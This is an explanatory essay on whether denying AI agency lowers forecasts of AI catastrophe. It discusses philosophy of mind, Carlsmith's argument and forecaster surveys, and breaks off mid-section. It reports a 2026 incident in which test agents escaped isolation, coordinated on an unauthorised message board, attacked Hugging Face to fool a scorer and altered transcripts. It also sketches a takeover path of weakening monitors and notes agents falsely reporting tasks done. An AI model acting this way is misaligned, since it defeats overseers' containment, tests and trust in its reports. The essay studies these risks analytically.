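# Whether ruling out AI agency removes the probability of catastrophe or moves it elsewhere

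## What does it mean to rule out AI agency?

A probability of AI catastrophe is someone's estimate of how likely AI is to cause a disaster on the largest scale, but definitions of the disaster vary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for harms that reach about a tenth of the world's population and still allow recovery, while *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity. Many such estimates rest largely on AI agents, meaning systems that pursue their own goals and that people could lose control of. Some philosophers and computer scientists, however, doubt that AI systems are agents in any real sense. A forecaster who came to share that doubt would presumably have to revise their estimate, but it is not obvious by how much.

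Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%. (The numbers here are illustrative.) Of those ten percentage points, 6 are for AI agents that escape human control, 2 are for misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause the harm, 1 is for accidents, and 1 is for structural failure, which means harm from competition, dependence or institutional change that no single person or system intends. The agency-dependent share of the estimate, the fraction that requires AI agency, is then 60%. If the forecaster comes to accept that AI has no agency and removes the 6 points, the estimate falls to 4%. This is a proportional fall, because the estimate drops by exactly the agency-dependent share. But some of the points could come back by other routes. People might build the agentless systems into agents, use them as weapons, or rely on them for something vital until they fail.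 If all 6 points came back, the estimate would stay at 10%.

Some catastrophes fall under more than one of the four headings. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment (systems pursuing the wrong ends) and systemic risk, and they treat accidents as something that makes the other kinds worse. They also expect most real cases to mix causes. For example, a criminal might release an AI agent and then lose control of it, which falls under two headings. The forecaster's sum works only if each imagined catastrophe is counted once, so this one belongs in the 6 points because it could not happen without an agent. The other 4 points cover catastrophes that could happen without one.

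### Mental agency and behavioural agency

The word "agency" covers two things, and a system can have one without the other. A system has mental agency if it acts from real beliefs, desires and intentions. It has behavioural agency if it reliably steers events toward some outcome across varied obstacles, whatever is going on inside it.

Philosophers of action have mostly written about mental agency. Their standard theory grew out of Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry. On Davidson's early account, a person acts intentionally when a desire and a matching belief cause the action in the right way and show why it made sense to the person. For example, someone walks to the station because she wants to be in Leeds and believes that the train goes there. Davidson later held that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires,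 which makes his account of agency a strict one.

In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Michael Bratman argued that desires and beliefs leave out intentions, which matter because people are "planning creatures". People decide in advance what to do, sometimes between options that attract them equally, and the resulting intentions coordinate their later actions. Intentions must also meet a stricter standard than desires. A person who knows there is only time for one can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but it would be irrational to intend both. Most philosophers of action now agree that intentions do not reduce to desires and beliefs. Bratman's account is still about mental agency, but it requires more than desires and beliefs. A system that has a picture of the world and preferences about it, but can't settle on a plan and keep to it, might count as an agent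 on Davidson's early account but not on Bratman's.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) counts a system as an agent if the "intentional stance" makes its behaviour "reliably and voluminously predictable". Taking this stance means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Chess players do this when they expect a chess computer to leave a knight alone because taking it would lose a rook. The stance is no help with a lectern, because we already know that the lectern will stay where it is without supposing that it wants to.

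That describes behavioural agency, because all the evidence is in what the system does. Dennett would reject the label if it implied that the beliefs are only apparent. He holds that a system that passes the test is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, a system that behaves this way cannot lack a mind. Most defenders of the standard theory disagree and require the right internal states as well as the right behaviour. So anyone who claims that AI systems act like agents but have no minds must reject Dennett's view.

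### Deflationism

Deflationism is the view that AI systems have no genuine mental states, and therefore no mental agency. The fullest recent examination of the case for it is *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), whose four authors, two of whom work at Google, oppose the view. The paper is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn by predicting the next fragment of text across a vast amount of human writing. The paper identifies two general lines of deflationist argument.

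The first deflationist argument is about robustness. If a language model passes a test of whether it can track what other people believe, then fails when small details of the story change, deflationists conclude that having the ability is no longer the best explanation of its success. A tutor would similarly suspect a student of memorising answers if she did well on that tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everybody else's. Grzankowski and colleagues accept the form of this reasoning but doubt how far it goes, because a failure can have another source. Language models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to the letters, so the trouble is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. People also fail in predictable ways without anyone inferring that they cannot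 think. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's ark.

The second line of argument is about causes. One version holds that a model reports feelings because its training text is full of such reports, so there is no need to suppose that it feels anything. John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, is the classic precursor. Another version holds that a model cannot have a mind because it has the wrong history. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

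Grzankowski and colleagues argue against the first form that a mechanical explanation rules out a mental one only if the two compete and the mechanical one is better. Neurons explain what people do at one level, yet few conclude that people have no beliefs. "It only multiplies matrices" also explains little, since it fits any output and predicts none of them. Supposing that a model can track other people's beliefs at least predicts how it will do on other tests. They accept that the argument has force against reports of conscious experience. Against the second form, they object that nobody has shown that language models fail to represent their readers' states of mind, particularly models tuned on human preferences. Cognitive scientists also still dispute what history, or what kind of body, a mind requires.

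The paper ends with a position called modest inflationism. On this view, a model can be said to have beliefs and desires in a thin sense, roughly that it has internal states with the right content and effects, but much more caution is needed about consciousness. The paper concedes that these thin accounts may be false as accounts of human belief, but argues that a system that met them would still have a real mental state of a thinner kind. A deflationist could fairly respond that the dispute was never about this thinner kind. The paper makes deflationism harder to prove but does not refute it.

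The two lines of argument affect risk estimates differently. A failure of robustness limits what a system can do, since one that breaks down when small details change will also be bad at steering events in a world where details keep changing. The argument from causes doesn't imply any such limit. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that "it only predicts the next word" is consistent with both shallow pattern-matching and a general ability, so a forecaster who accepts that description learns nothing about what the system will do.

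### The systems that Carlsmith worries about

Carlsmith describes the kind of system that the 6 points are usually for, which has three properties. The first is advanced capability, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, meaning that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. The third is strategic awareness, meaning that its models can represent, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

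Carlsmith does not require agency to be mental, though he describes it in terms of "objectives" and "plans." A system qualifies if it behaves enough like a planner with a model of the world to justify the same predictions, however it represents things internally. If there is any further difference between really planning and behaving just as a planner would, by hypothesis it does not affect any prediction. A deflationist can therefore accept every premise of Carlsmith's argument.

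Carlsmith counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, as an agentic planner, but not thermostats or balls rolling downhill. AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself make a system an agentic planner, because the system does not produce the plan to promote an objective of its own. However, Carlsmith says that a system that can only answer questions may count as an agent if it does the right sort of planning to produce its answers. Limiting a system's outputs therefore does not prove that it lacks behavioural agency, even though question-answering systems are the standard example of non-agentic AI.

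Carlsmith also explains why agency matters so much in estimates like the forecaster's. A capable system that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the effort. The harm from a system that doesn't seek power is limited by the power it already has, and Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct such harm before it became existential.

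### A matter of degree

These properties all arise gradually. Dennett illustrates this with a thermostat. A simple thermostat has so little connection with the world that it could just as well control the water level in a tank. He then imagines adding an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy boiler fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device less suited to any job except heating that room, and makes it more natural to say that the device has beliefs about the room.

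Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, defines a system as having agency *to the extent that* it adapts its behaviour robustly, across a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. A chess program does this well only within chess. A language model operates in almost every environment, but an irrelevant feature of a prompt's wording may change what it does. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, instead describe levels of agency, from things that merely sense and respond, through agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, to agents that reflect on their own attitudes and assess them rationally. These levels are mostly mental because they want to know which systems might deserve moral concern. They note an unresolved dispute over whether beliefs and desires require consciousness. A system could have a high degree of agency by Ward's definition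 without that dispute being settled.

The behavioural definition becomes awkward at the low end of the scale. Carlsmith mentions an example that the researcher Katja Grace often uses, a fire, which tends to bring about one kind of outcome fairly robustly and so satisfies many proposed definitions of agency. But a fire can't get around a wide river. The definition therefore depends heavily on the phrase "varied obstacles", and how varied they must be is a matter for decision. For a forecast, a sensible threshold is the amount of agency that the 6-point scenarios require. Ruling out that much agency is a weaker claim than ruling out all goal-directedness, and a better one to debate.

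### Three conditions that a forecaster might mean

A forecaster who accepts "no agency" may only have become a deflationist, who thinks AI has no mind but expects it to behave exactly as before. If the 6 points are for systems of the kind Carlsmith describes, they stay under the same heading, and the estimate remains 10%.

Alternatively, developers build AI that lacks behavioural agency but could acquire it. Ward describes how developers already place language models inside software that gives them tools such as internet search. Such software, called a scaffold, also gives the model a goal and memory and runs it in a loop. Carlsmith allows that an agentic planner may consist of many interacting systems, none of which is a planner by itself. An inspector could therefore certify every component as non-agentic and still miss that the whole system is an agent. How much of the 6 points remains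 under this condition depends on how likely somebody is to assemble such a system and how dangerous it would be.

The most demanding condition is that behavioural agency stays absent. Nobody builds it in or adds it later, and it does not emerge from training or from combining parts. This is the only condition under which the 6 points certainly disappear, which leaves the question of whether the other 4 grow. It is a strong assumption. Long and colleagues reported in 2024 that large technology companies and startups were investing heavily in more agentic systems, and Carlsmith's first reason for expecting such systems is that planning is useful for many tasks people want done.

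### What "given no agency" asks

A conditional probability is the chance that one thing is true given that another is, such as the chance of rain given a dark sky. Carlsmith's argument is a chain of such probabilities. He estimates how likely it is that his three-property systems become feasible, then how likely strong incentives to build them are if they are feasible, and so on through six premises. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of the whole scenario, which he put at about 5% by 2070 and later at more than 10%. If nobody can build such systems, the first probability is zero, and so is the product. But that zero applies only to this scenario, and Carlsmith says AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways.

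The forecaster's 10% covers all the stories and averages over futures with and without AI agents. The probability of catastrophe given no agency, in the durable sense, is the share of futures without agents that end in catastrophe. Suppose the forecaster imagines 1,000 equally likely futures, 800 with AI agents and 200 without. Under the original estimate, 100 of these futures end in catastrophe, 60 of them because of escaped agents. Those 60 are all among the 800, but the other 40 could be in either group.

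| Where the other 40 catastrophes fall | Futures | From escaped agents | From other causes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly: futures with agents | 800 | 60 | 32 | 11.5% |
| Evenly: futures without agents | 200 | 0 | 8 | 4% |
| Unevenly: futures with agents | 800 | 60 | 20 | 10% |
| Unevenly: futures without agents | 200 | 0 | 20 | 10% |

In the even case, misuse, accidents and structural failures are as common without agents as with them, and ruling out agency leaves a 4% probability of catastrophe, the same as a proportional fall would give. In the uneven case, these failures are four times as common without agents as with them, perhaps because people trust a mere tool with more than they would trust an agent, and the probability is 10%. Both cases fit the forecaster's original figures of 6, 2, 1 and 1, so those figures alone don't determine which answer is right.

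## Does denying that machines have minds lower the risk?

A forecaster who becomes a deflationist, but expects AI systems to behave exactly as before, seems to have no reason to change the 10%. But in "What Your Computer Can't Know", an October 2014 review in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle argued that because computers have no minds, people need not fear that superintelligent ones will turn on them. His main target was *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far more intelligent than people could escape human control. Searle's objection is common enough that Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists "AI Can't be Conscious" among the standard objections to worrying about AI, separately from "AI Can be Just a Tool".

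### Searle's argument

The argument starts from what a computation is. As Ned O'Gorman explains in The Hedgehog Review (2014), Searle separates things that exist whatever anyone thinks about them, such as mountains and molecules, from things that exist only because of people's attitudes, such as money and marriage. He puts a machine's computation in the second group. Physically, a computer is a set of circuits switching on and off, and it counts as adding or playing chess only because conscious people interpret the switching that way.

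Searle then argues that modelling a thing does not reproduce what it does. An artificial heart pumps blood but a computer model of a heart doesn't, and similarly, modelling a mind does not give a program one. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for matching symbols, without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle allows that people might one day build a machine that duplicates whatever in the brain causes consciousness. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, adds on his behalf that more processing power seems unlikely to be enough, since a laptop, unlike a mouse, can't feel fear or desire.

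Searle's next premise is that only a conscious being can really want anything. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, quotes his conclusion that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Finally, Searle says that anyone who fears a malicious superintelligence must suppose that its malice is real. He argues that real malice requires consciousness, which computers lack, and concludes that the prospect of such computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves, is not a real danger".

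Searle concedes that the right behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody cares whether a computer that flies a plane is conscious. He also grants that it is easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human they recognise. Levine similarly concludes that people can still misuse computers, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. In the forecaster's terms, Searle would remove the 6 points for escaped agents and keep the 2 for misuse.

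Only the premise about malice concerns danger, and it is the weakest one. If everything Searle says about minds is true, no machine will ever kill people out of malice, but a machine might still kill them without it. His own example of the robots shows that a machine doesn't need desires to kill. To remove the 6 points, he must also claim that a machine behaves this way only if some person intends it to, and nothing about consciousness supports that claim.

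### Three replies

MIRI replied that Searle had misread Bostrom, whose worry is about machines that plan and predict well. Bostrom says in a footnote that he makes no assumption about whether a machine could have "true intentionality", because the question seems irrelevant to his concerns. Searle had argued that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, does not literally play chess because it is not conscious of playing. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush him. He would want to know which squares the knight tends to reach, and would not care whether Deep Blue counts as a "chess player".

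This answers Searle's point about malice, but MIRI also needs an example of harm that no person intends, or Searle could count every case as misuse. MIRI uses Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when its faulty code made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes. The case shows that software can do great harm without anyone's malice, but the code was not steering toward the loss or working around people who tried to prevent it. The case therefore belongs with the forecaster's 1 point for accidents and is not enough to support the 6 points.

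The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, makes two arguments for the risk that don't assume a mind. First, suppose that a system chooses values for *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them. Because nothing in the objective protects the rest, the system will often set them to extreme values if that improves the result even slightly. For example, a system that schedules deliveries purely for speed may increase noise and danger to pedestrians. If people need one of the neglected variables to stay within bounds, a better optimiser does them more harm. Second, a capable system will tend to preserve itself and acquire resources because both help it complete its task, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Neither argument establishes how much control such a system would have over the things people need.

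The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, grants Searle the Chinese Room argument but rejects his conclusion that a mindless machine could never set out to destroy humanity. Häggström uses the term "z-desires" for states that function as desires in an unconscious machine. The z stands for "zombie", the philosophers' term for something that behaves like a person but has no experience. Searle has admitted that a program could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. A human being can form a desire to wipe out humanity, so a computer duplicate of that person could form the matching z-desire and act on it in the same way. Searle must accept this or withdraw his admission. The argument works against Searle's conclusion, but it doesn't show how likely a mindless machine is to try to destroy humanity, and today's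 AI systems are not copies of brains.

Häggström's other, more ordinary example is a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions by playing many fast games against versions of itself. It may end up moving both rooks to the c-file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. Häggström asks why a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips could not come to z-desire the end of humanity in the same way. The chess example refutes the idea that a person must supply every aim, because it shows that training can produce subgoals nobody wrote. But the rules of chess limit everything the program can do. To develop a subgoal of removing people, a system would need to model people and what they might do to stop it, which Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. The example therefore doesn't show how often training would produce a dangerous subgoal.

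Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, objects to Searle's remark that "what matters are the inner mental processes, not the external behavior". Hibbard thinks Searle has this backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Searle was writing about how to build an artificial brain, and his remark is reasonable for that purpose, since a machine could behave like a brain without being conscious. But the remark doesn't help in judging whether a machine is dangerous. Hibbard points out that Google put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe, and nobody first had to settle whether the cars were conscious.

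### When behaviour fixes the outcome

The principle behind these replies can be stated exactly. Let B be a full description of how AI systems behave, including what they would do in every situation they might meet. If B fixes what happens to the world, then

P(catastrophe | B, no minds) = P(catastrophe | B).

A forecaster who already knows B learns nothing more about the outcome from being told that the systems have no minds. MIRI compares this with the way people can predict what a bear is likely to do, and keep out of its way, without knowing whether bears are conscious.

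No forecaster knows B, of course, so the estimate has to average over the ways AI systems might behave:

P(catastrophe | no minds) = the sum, over every possible B, of P(catastrophe | B) × P(B | no minds).

Deflationism can change the estimate only through the second factor, which is how likely each kind of behaviour is if the systems have no minds. Suppose, again for illustration, that the forecaster's 6 points came from a 60% chance that AI systems will steer events persistently enough to be dangerous, and a 10% chance of catastrophe from escaped agents if they do. If the forecaster sees no reason in deflationism to change the 60%, the 6 points remain. If the forecaster concludes from it that mindless systems usually lose track of what they are doing, the forecaster might cut the 60% to 30%. The 6 points would then become 3, and the whole estimate would fall from 10% to 7%.

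Someone who thinks that minds cause behaviour can accept all of this and still expect systems without minds to behave differently, which the second factor allows for. The equation has two limits. First, people's beliefs about machine minds may affect how they use the machines, so the comparison has to hold those beliefs fixed too. Second, the definition of catastrophe matters. As MIRI notes, a conscious AI's welfare would count morally, so a forecaster whose definition included the suffering of AI systems would need to know whether they could suffer. A forecaster who defined catastrophe as human disempowerment, as Carlsmith does, would not need to know this.

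### What a mindless system might be unable to do

A deflationist's best answer is therefore to predict how a system without real goals would behave. If real goals help to sustain a long effort, such a system may be less coherent, persistent or capable over long tasks. MIRI concedes that AI might need human-like consciousness to match people's ability to plan, since nobody knows which problem consciousness evolved to solve.

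One view is that people notice and correct their mistakes because they want something. A woman who wants to be in Leeds will get off the train when she notices it is going to London. A system that only produces a plausible next step might carry on after a similar mistake, so small errors would add up quickly. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will finish about 37% of tasks with 100 steps, but only about 0.004% of tasks with 1,000.

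In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport suggests that when a scaffold runs a language model through thousands of rounds, the system almost certainly ends up with a garbled version of its intended goal, as in a game of telephone. He expects these systems to do real damage even with garbled goals, because nobody can predict what they will do.

Levine makes a different prediction, that computers will not object if people rewrite their instructions to stay in charge. But a system with no feelings about being interrupted may still work around the interruption if its training has favoured whatever gets the task done.

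Several kinds of evidence would help decide between these predictions. Researchers could measure whether success on long tasks falls faster than expected from the error rate on single steps. They could also remove a tool or change the circumstances halfway through a task and see whether the agent recovers and continues toward the goal. To test resistance to control, they could set a task that the agent can't finish if it is shut down. Finally, they could track whether the limit persists with further training. If a lack of mind causes the limit, training that leaves systems just as mindless should not remove it.

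Some results support the deflationists. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of language-model agents in realistic settings, found several cases where an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. This shows that the agents were unreliable, but it is weak evidence that they lack minds, since people also report unfinished work as finished. Deflationists would have a stronger case if they predicted which tasks mindless systems will fail at.

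### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. AI agents under test got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full ability, and the agents' actions were an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the test tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day in August as OpenAI's report. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

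METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

A mistake in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks. They soon worked out the answers by a route the rules did not allow. In their written reasoning, they predicted that the scoring program would check how they had got the answers, though it had no such check. Large groups of agents then spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. One agent passed its research to another, which sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments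 that would help the rest. Many joined the attack despite writing that it was outside their task.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. During the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

Searle could accept that the agents sent messages, entered systems and copied private data, because those events happened whether or not the agents had real desires. In Häggström's vocabulary, the agents had a z-belief about the scorer and made a z-decision to attack. The incident also bears on the claim that a person must intend the harm, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack only particular test programs in a specified way, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

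It is less certain why the agents acted than what they did. Newport points out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its output, and may borrow from science fiction in its training text. METR relied partly on this reasoning. It also used AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and these sometimes uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. Still, a claim about motive can be tested as a prediction. One of Newport's readers commented that if the agents had not "believed" in the check, they would probably not have done much of what they did. Someone could rerun the test with a clear statement that the scorer looks only at the answer, and a deflationist and an opponent could agree about what the result would show.

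The incident is evidence against the stronger claims about incoherence. The agents kept at a problem for days, changed methods when one failed, and handed work on to each other. After OpenAI erased a message board on 6 July, agents were using new ones by 8 July. Some of this persistence and cooperation probably came from training. METR describes the research model as highly persistent, and one researcher told the investigators that its training had included collaboration with other agents. The behaviour is still real, even if training may explain it. A deflationist can fairly reply that the agents showed poor judgment, because they spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist when they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

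It is much harder to say whether behaviour like this could grow into a catastrophe. The agents were pursuing test scores. METR found that they altered their transcripts to fool the scorer, but found no sign that they meant to fool people. Some of the agents that lost access to Hugging Face noted this and waited. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. To disempower humanity, they would have had to keep going while people tried to stop them, and gain control of far more than one company's servers.

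Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), written in a personal capacity, she says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with cases from six months earlier, which involved single agents cheating on tests. She argues that another jump of that size could lead agents to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company, and she expects them to be capable of this within six months. They could then draw in newer models and weaken the systems that monitor them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gradually take control of it. By then, governments and armies might already depend on the company's systems.

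Her argument relies on a trend continuing, but two points six months apart are weak evidence of a trend. Its later steps also require people to hand over a great deal of control and fail to notice what is happening. In the sum over possible behaviours, the incident should raise a forecaster's probability that AI systems will act persistently and together. It provides much less information about the probability of catastrophe if they do.

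### Deflationists after the incident

Deflationists drew different conclusions from these events. Newport denies that any entity was plotting, but considers the system dangerous. He wants companies to stop running such experiments and regulators to hold them strictly liable for the damage. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that the models have no autonomy or intent, and that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. The mathematician Ann Dooms, in an article republished by VUB, her university in Brussels, also sees no malicious intent and blames inadequate scoring and detection. All three put the responsibility on people, which doesn't require them to think that the systems are safe.

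The philosopher Maarten Boudry is more reassuring. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, he argues that evolved creatures have goals that are tied to survival and carry over from one situation to another, whereas people give AI short-sighted objectives. A chess engine works single-mindedly toward checkmate, yet it does nothing to stop someone from switching it off just before the winning move. He sees no reason why programmers could not make every objective hold only until further notice. He adds that nothing suggests the Hugging Face agents resisted being shut down, and that the matter ended when Hugging Face intervened.

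That evidence is thin. Most of the agents stopped too abruptly to resist anything, and METR notes that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Boudry also concedes that because AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of people resisting death, they might come to imitate self-preservation in a way that is "behaviorally indistinguishable" from the real thing. He therefore supports hard limits on autonomous agents that run for long periods without proper safeguards.

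His reassurance depends mostly on how AI systems get their goals, and much less on whether they have minds. A conscious machine that people had designed might also lack any drive to survive, and a mindless one might learn to act as if it had one. The mindless machine would then be as hard to switch off as if the drive were real.

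## How much of the estimated risk do forecasters tie to AI agency?

The forecaster's 6 points out of 10 are an invented example. Real forecasters seldom publish the share of their estimate that requires AI agents, so readers have to infer it from surveys and forecasts made for other purposes. The resulting estimates range from about 30% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how people define a catastrophe and which scenarios they count as agentic.

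### An estimate made only of agents

Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of his six premises. A group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, later did the same for Good Judgment, a forecasting company. Carlsmith reports their final figures, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each running product in the table is the probability that a premise and all those before it are true.

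| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build capable, planning, strategically aware AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
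| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%, his original estimate. The superforecasters' median probabilities multiply to only 0.2%, but they gave the argument as a whole 1%. These two figures can differ because the product of the medians need not equal the median of each forecaster's product.

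All of Carlsmith's estimate depends on agency, because it covers only scenarios that meet all his premises, and the first premise requires agency. The estimate excludes futures where AI gives power to the wrong people and futures where badly designed systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit the premises, such as a system that lacks one of his three properties.

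Carlsmith says he would feel "a *lot* less worried" for the next half-century if one of the premises turned out to be false. That is not quite an estimate of the risk without agency, because the first premise can fail in two ways. AI might never outperform the best humans at science or hacking, or it might outperform them without planning anything. His relief at the first possibility would be little evidence of how worried he would be about the second.

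The second premise is more relevant here. Carlsmith gives it a 20% chance of being false, mainly because people might do the same work with collections of specialised systems that don't together form an agent, or with networks that don't really plan. Non-agentic systems would then be "basically the only game in town". Multiplying 65% by 20% gives a 13% chance that agents are feasible but people have little reason to build them. A forecaster who has ruled out agency would want to know how many of those futures end in catastrophe, but Carlsmith doesn't estimate this.

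### Most of the disagreement is about what agents would do

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's argument gave their own overall estimates, which range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). The median is a little under 3%.

The nine reviewers who gave a number for every premise disagreed more about what happens once people have the means and the motive to build agents than about whether people will have them. Their combined estimates for the first two premises, which cover means and motive, range from 15% to 69%. For the other four, which cover what happens next, they range from 0.00015% to 63%. Without Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate, that range is still 1.7% to 63%. The superforecasters fit the same pattern. Compared with Carlsmith, they thought agents were more likely, but thought it much less likely that agents would disempower anyone.

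Ruling out AI agency could therefore lower one forecaster's risk estimate from 65% to nearly zero. An estimate of 0.4% could fall by at most 0.4 percentage points, even if the forecaster fully expects AI agents to run much of the economy.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, found a similar split. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and argument. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by then. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how long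 AI would take to far surpass people, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The worried group would presumably lower its estimate a lot if it became convinced that AI would have no goals at all, whereas the sceptics had little room to lower theirs.

The forecaster Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, put the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at 30% by 2070, and from any route involving AI at roughly 35–40%. His estimates imply that between 75% and 86% of the risk depends on AI agency. If ruling out agency removed that share, a 5–10% chance of catastrophe would remain. The share could be a little higher, because the remainder may include catastrophes caused by unusual agents that don't fit Carlsmith's premises.

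In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland also criticizes Carlsmith's method for focusing on avoiding catastrophe instead of on what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Each added condition for catastrophe lowers the estimated risk, while each added condition for safety would raise it, so he thinks the method may make estimates too low. If a forecaster breaks only the agentic scenario into steps and estimates the others whole, the same bias would make the share of risk that depends on agency look too small. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and still got about 5%, though he admits that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six.

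### A tree with no catastrophe on the non-agentic branch

*AI Probability Trees* reports estimates for AI by 2040 that Katja Grace gave in an interview. She put a 50% chance on AI tools that could run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff. If such tools exist, she put a 70% chance (range 60–90%) on agentic AI controlling most resources, including whatever its own tools control. She expects people to build agents because they are economically valuable. Her intuition is that human extinction probably requires agency.

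The interviewer turned Grace's answers into a tree of possible futures. The tree gives "doom" a 15% probability, all of it from agents with bad goals. It gives another 15% to a branch where AI is extremely competent but not agentic. An ordinary person could use such AI to run a hedge fund or part of a government, but would have to supply the vision. The tree puts no catastrophe on this branch, so 100% of Grace's estimated risk depends on AI agency.

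That result depends heavily on how the interviewer drew the tree. He limited the question of how often AI would serve bad goals to futures where agents are in charge, but a non-agentic tool that lets one person run part of a government would also help someone who wanted to seize a government. If a tenth of the non-agentic futures ended in catastrophe, they would add 1.5 percentage points to the total. Grace also imagines that some of these futures contain very impressive agents that don't do most of the work.

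### How the share changes with the classification

A survey from August 2020 comes closer to measuring the share directly, although it predates ChatGPT and today's AI agents. The organisers wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Each respondent assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and gave a probability for each of five scenarios and for "other". These answers have the same form as a forecaster's agency-dependent share, which is the probability that agents were responsible given that a catastrophe happened.

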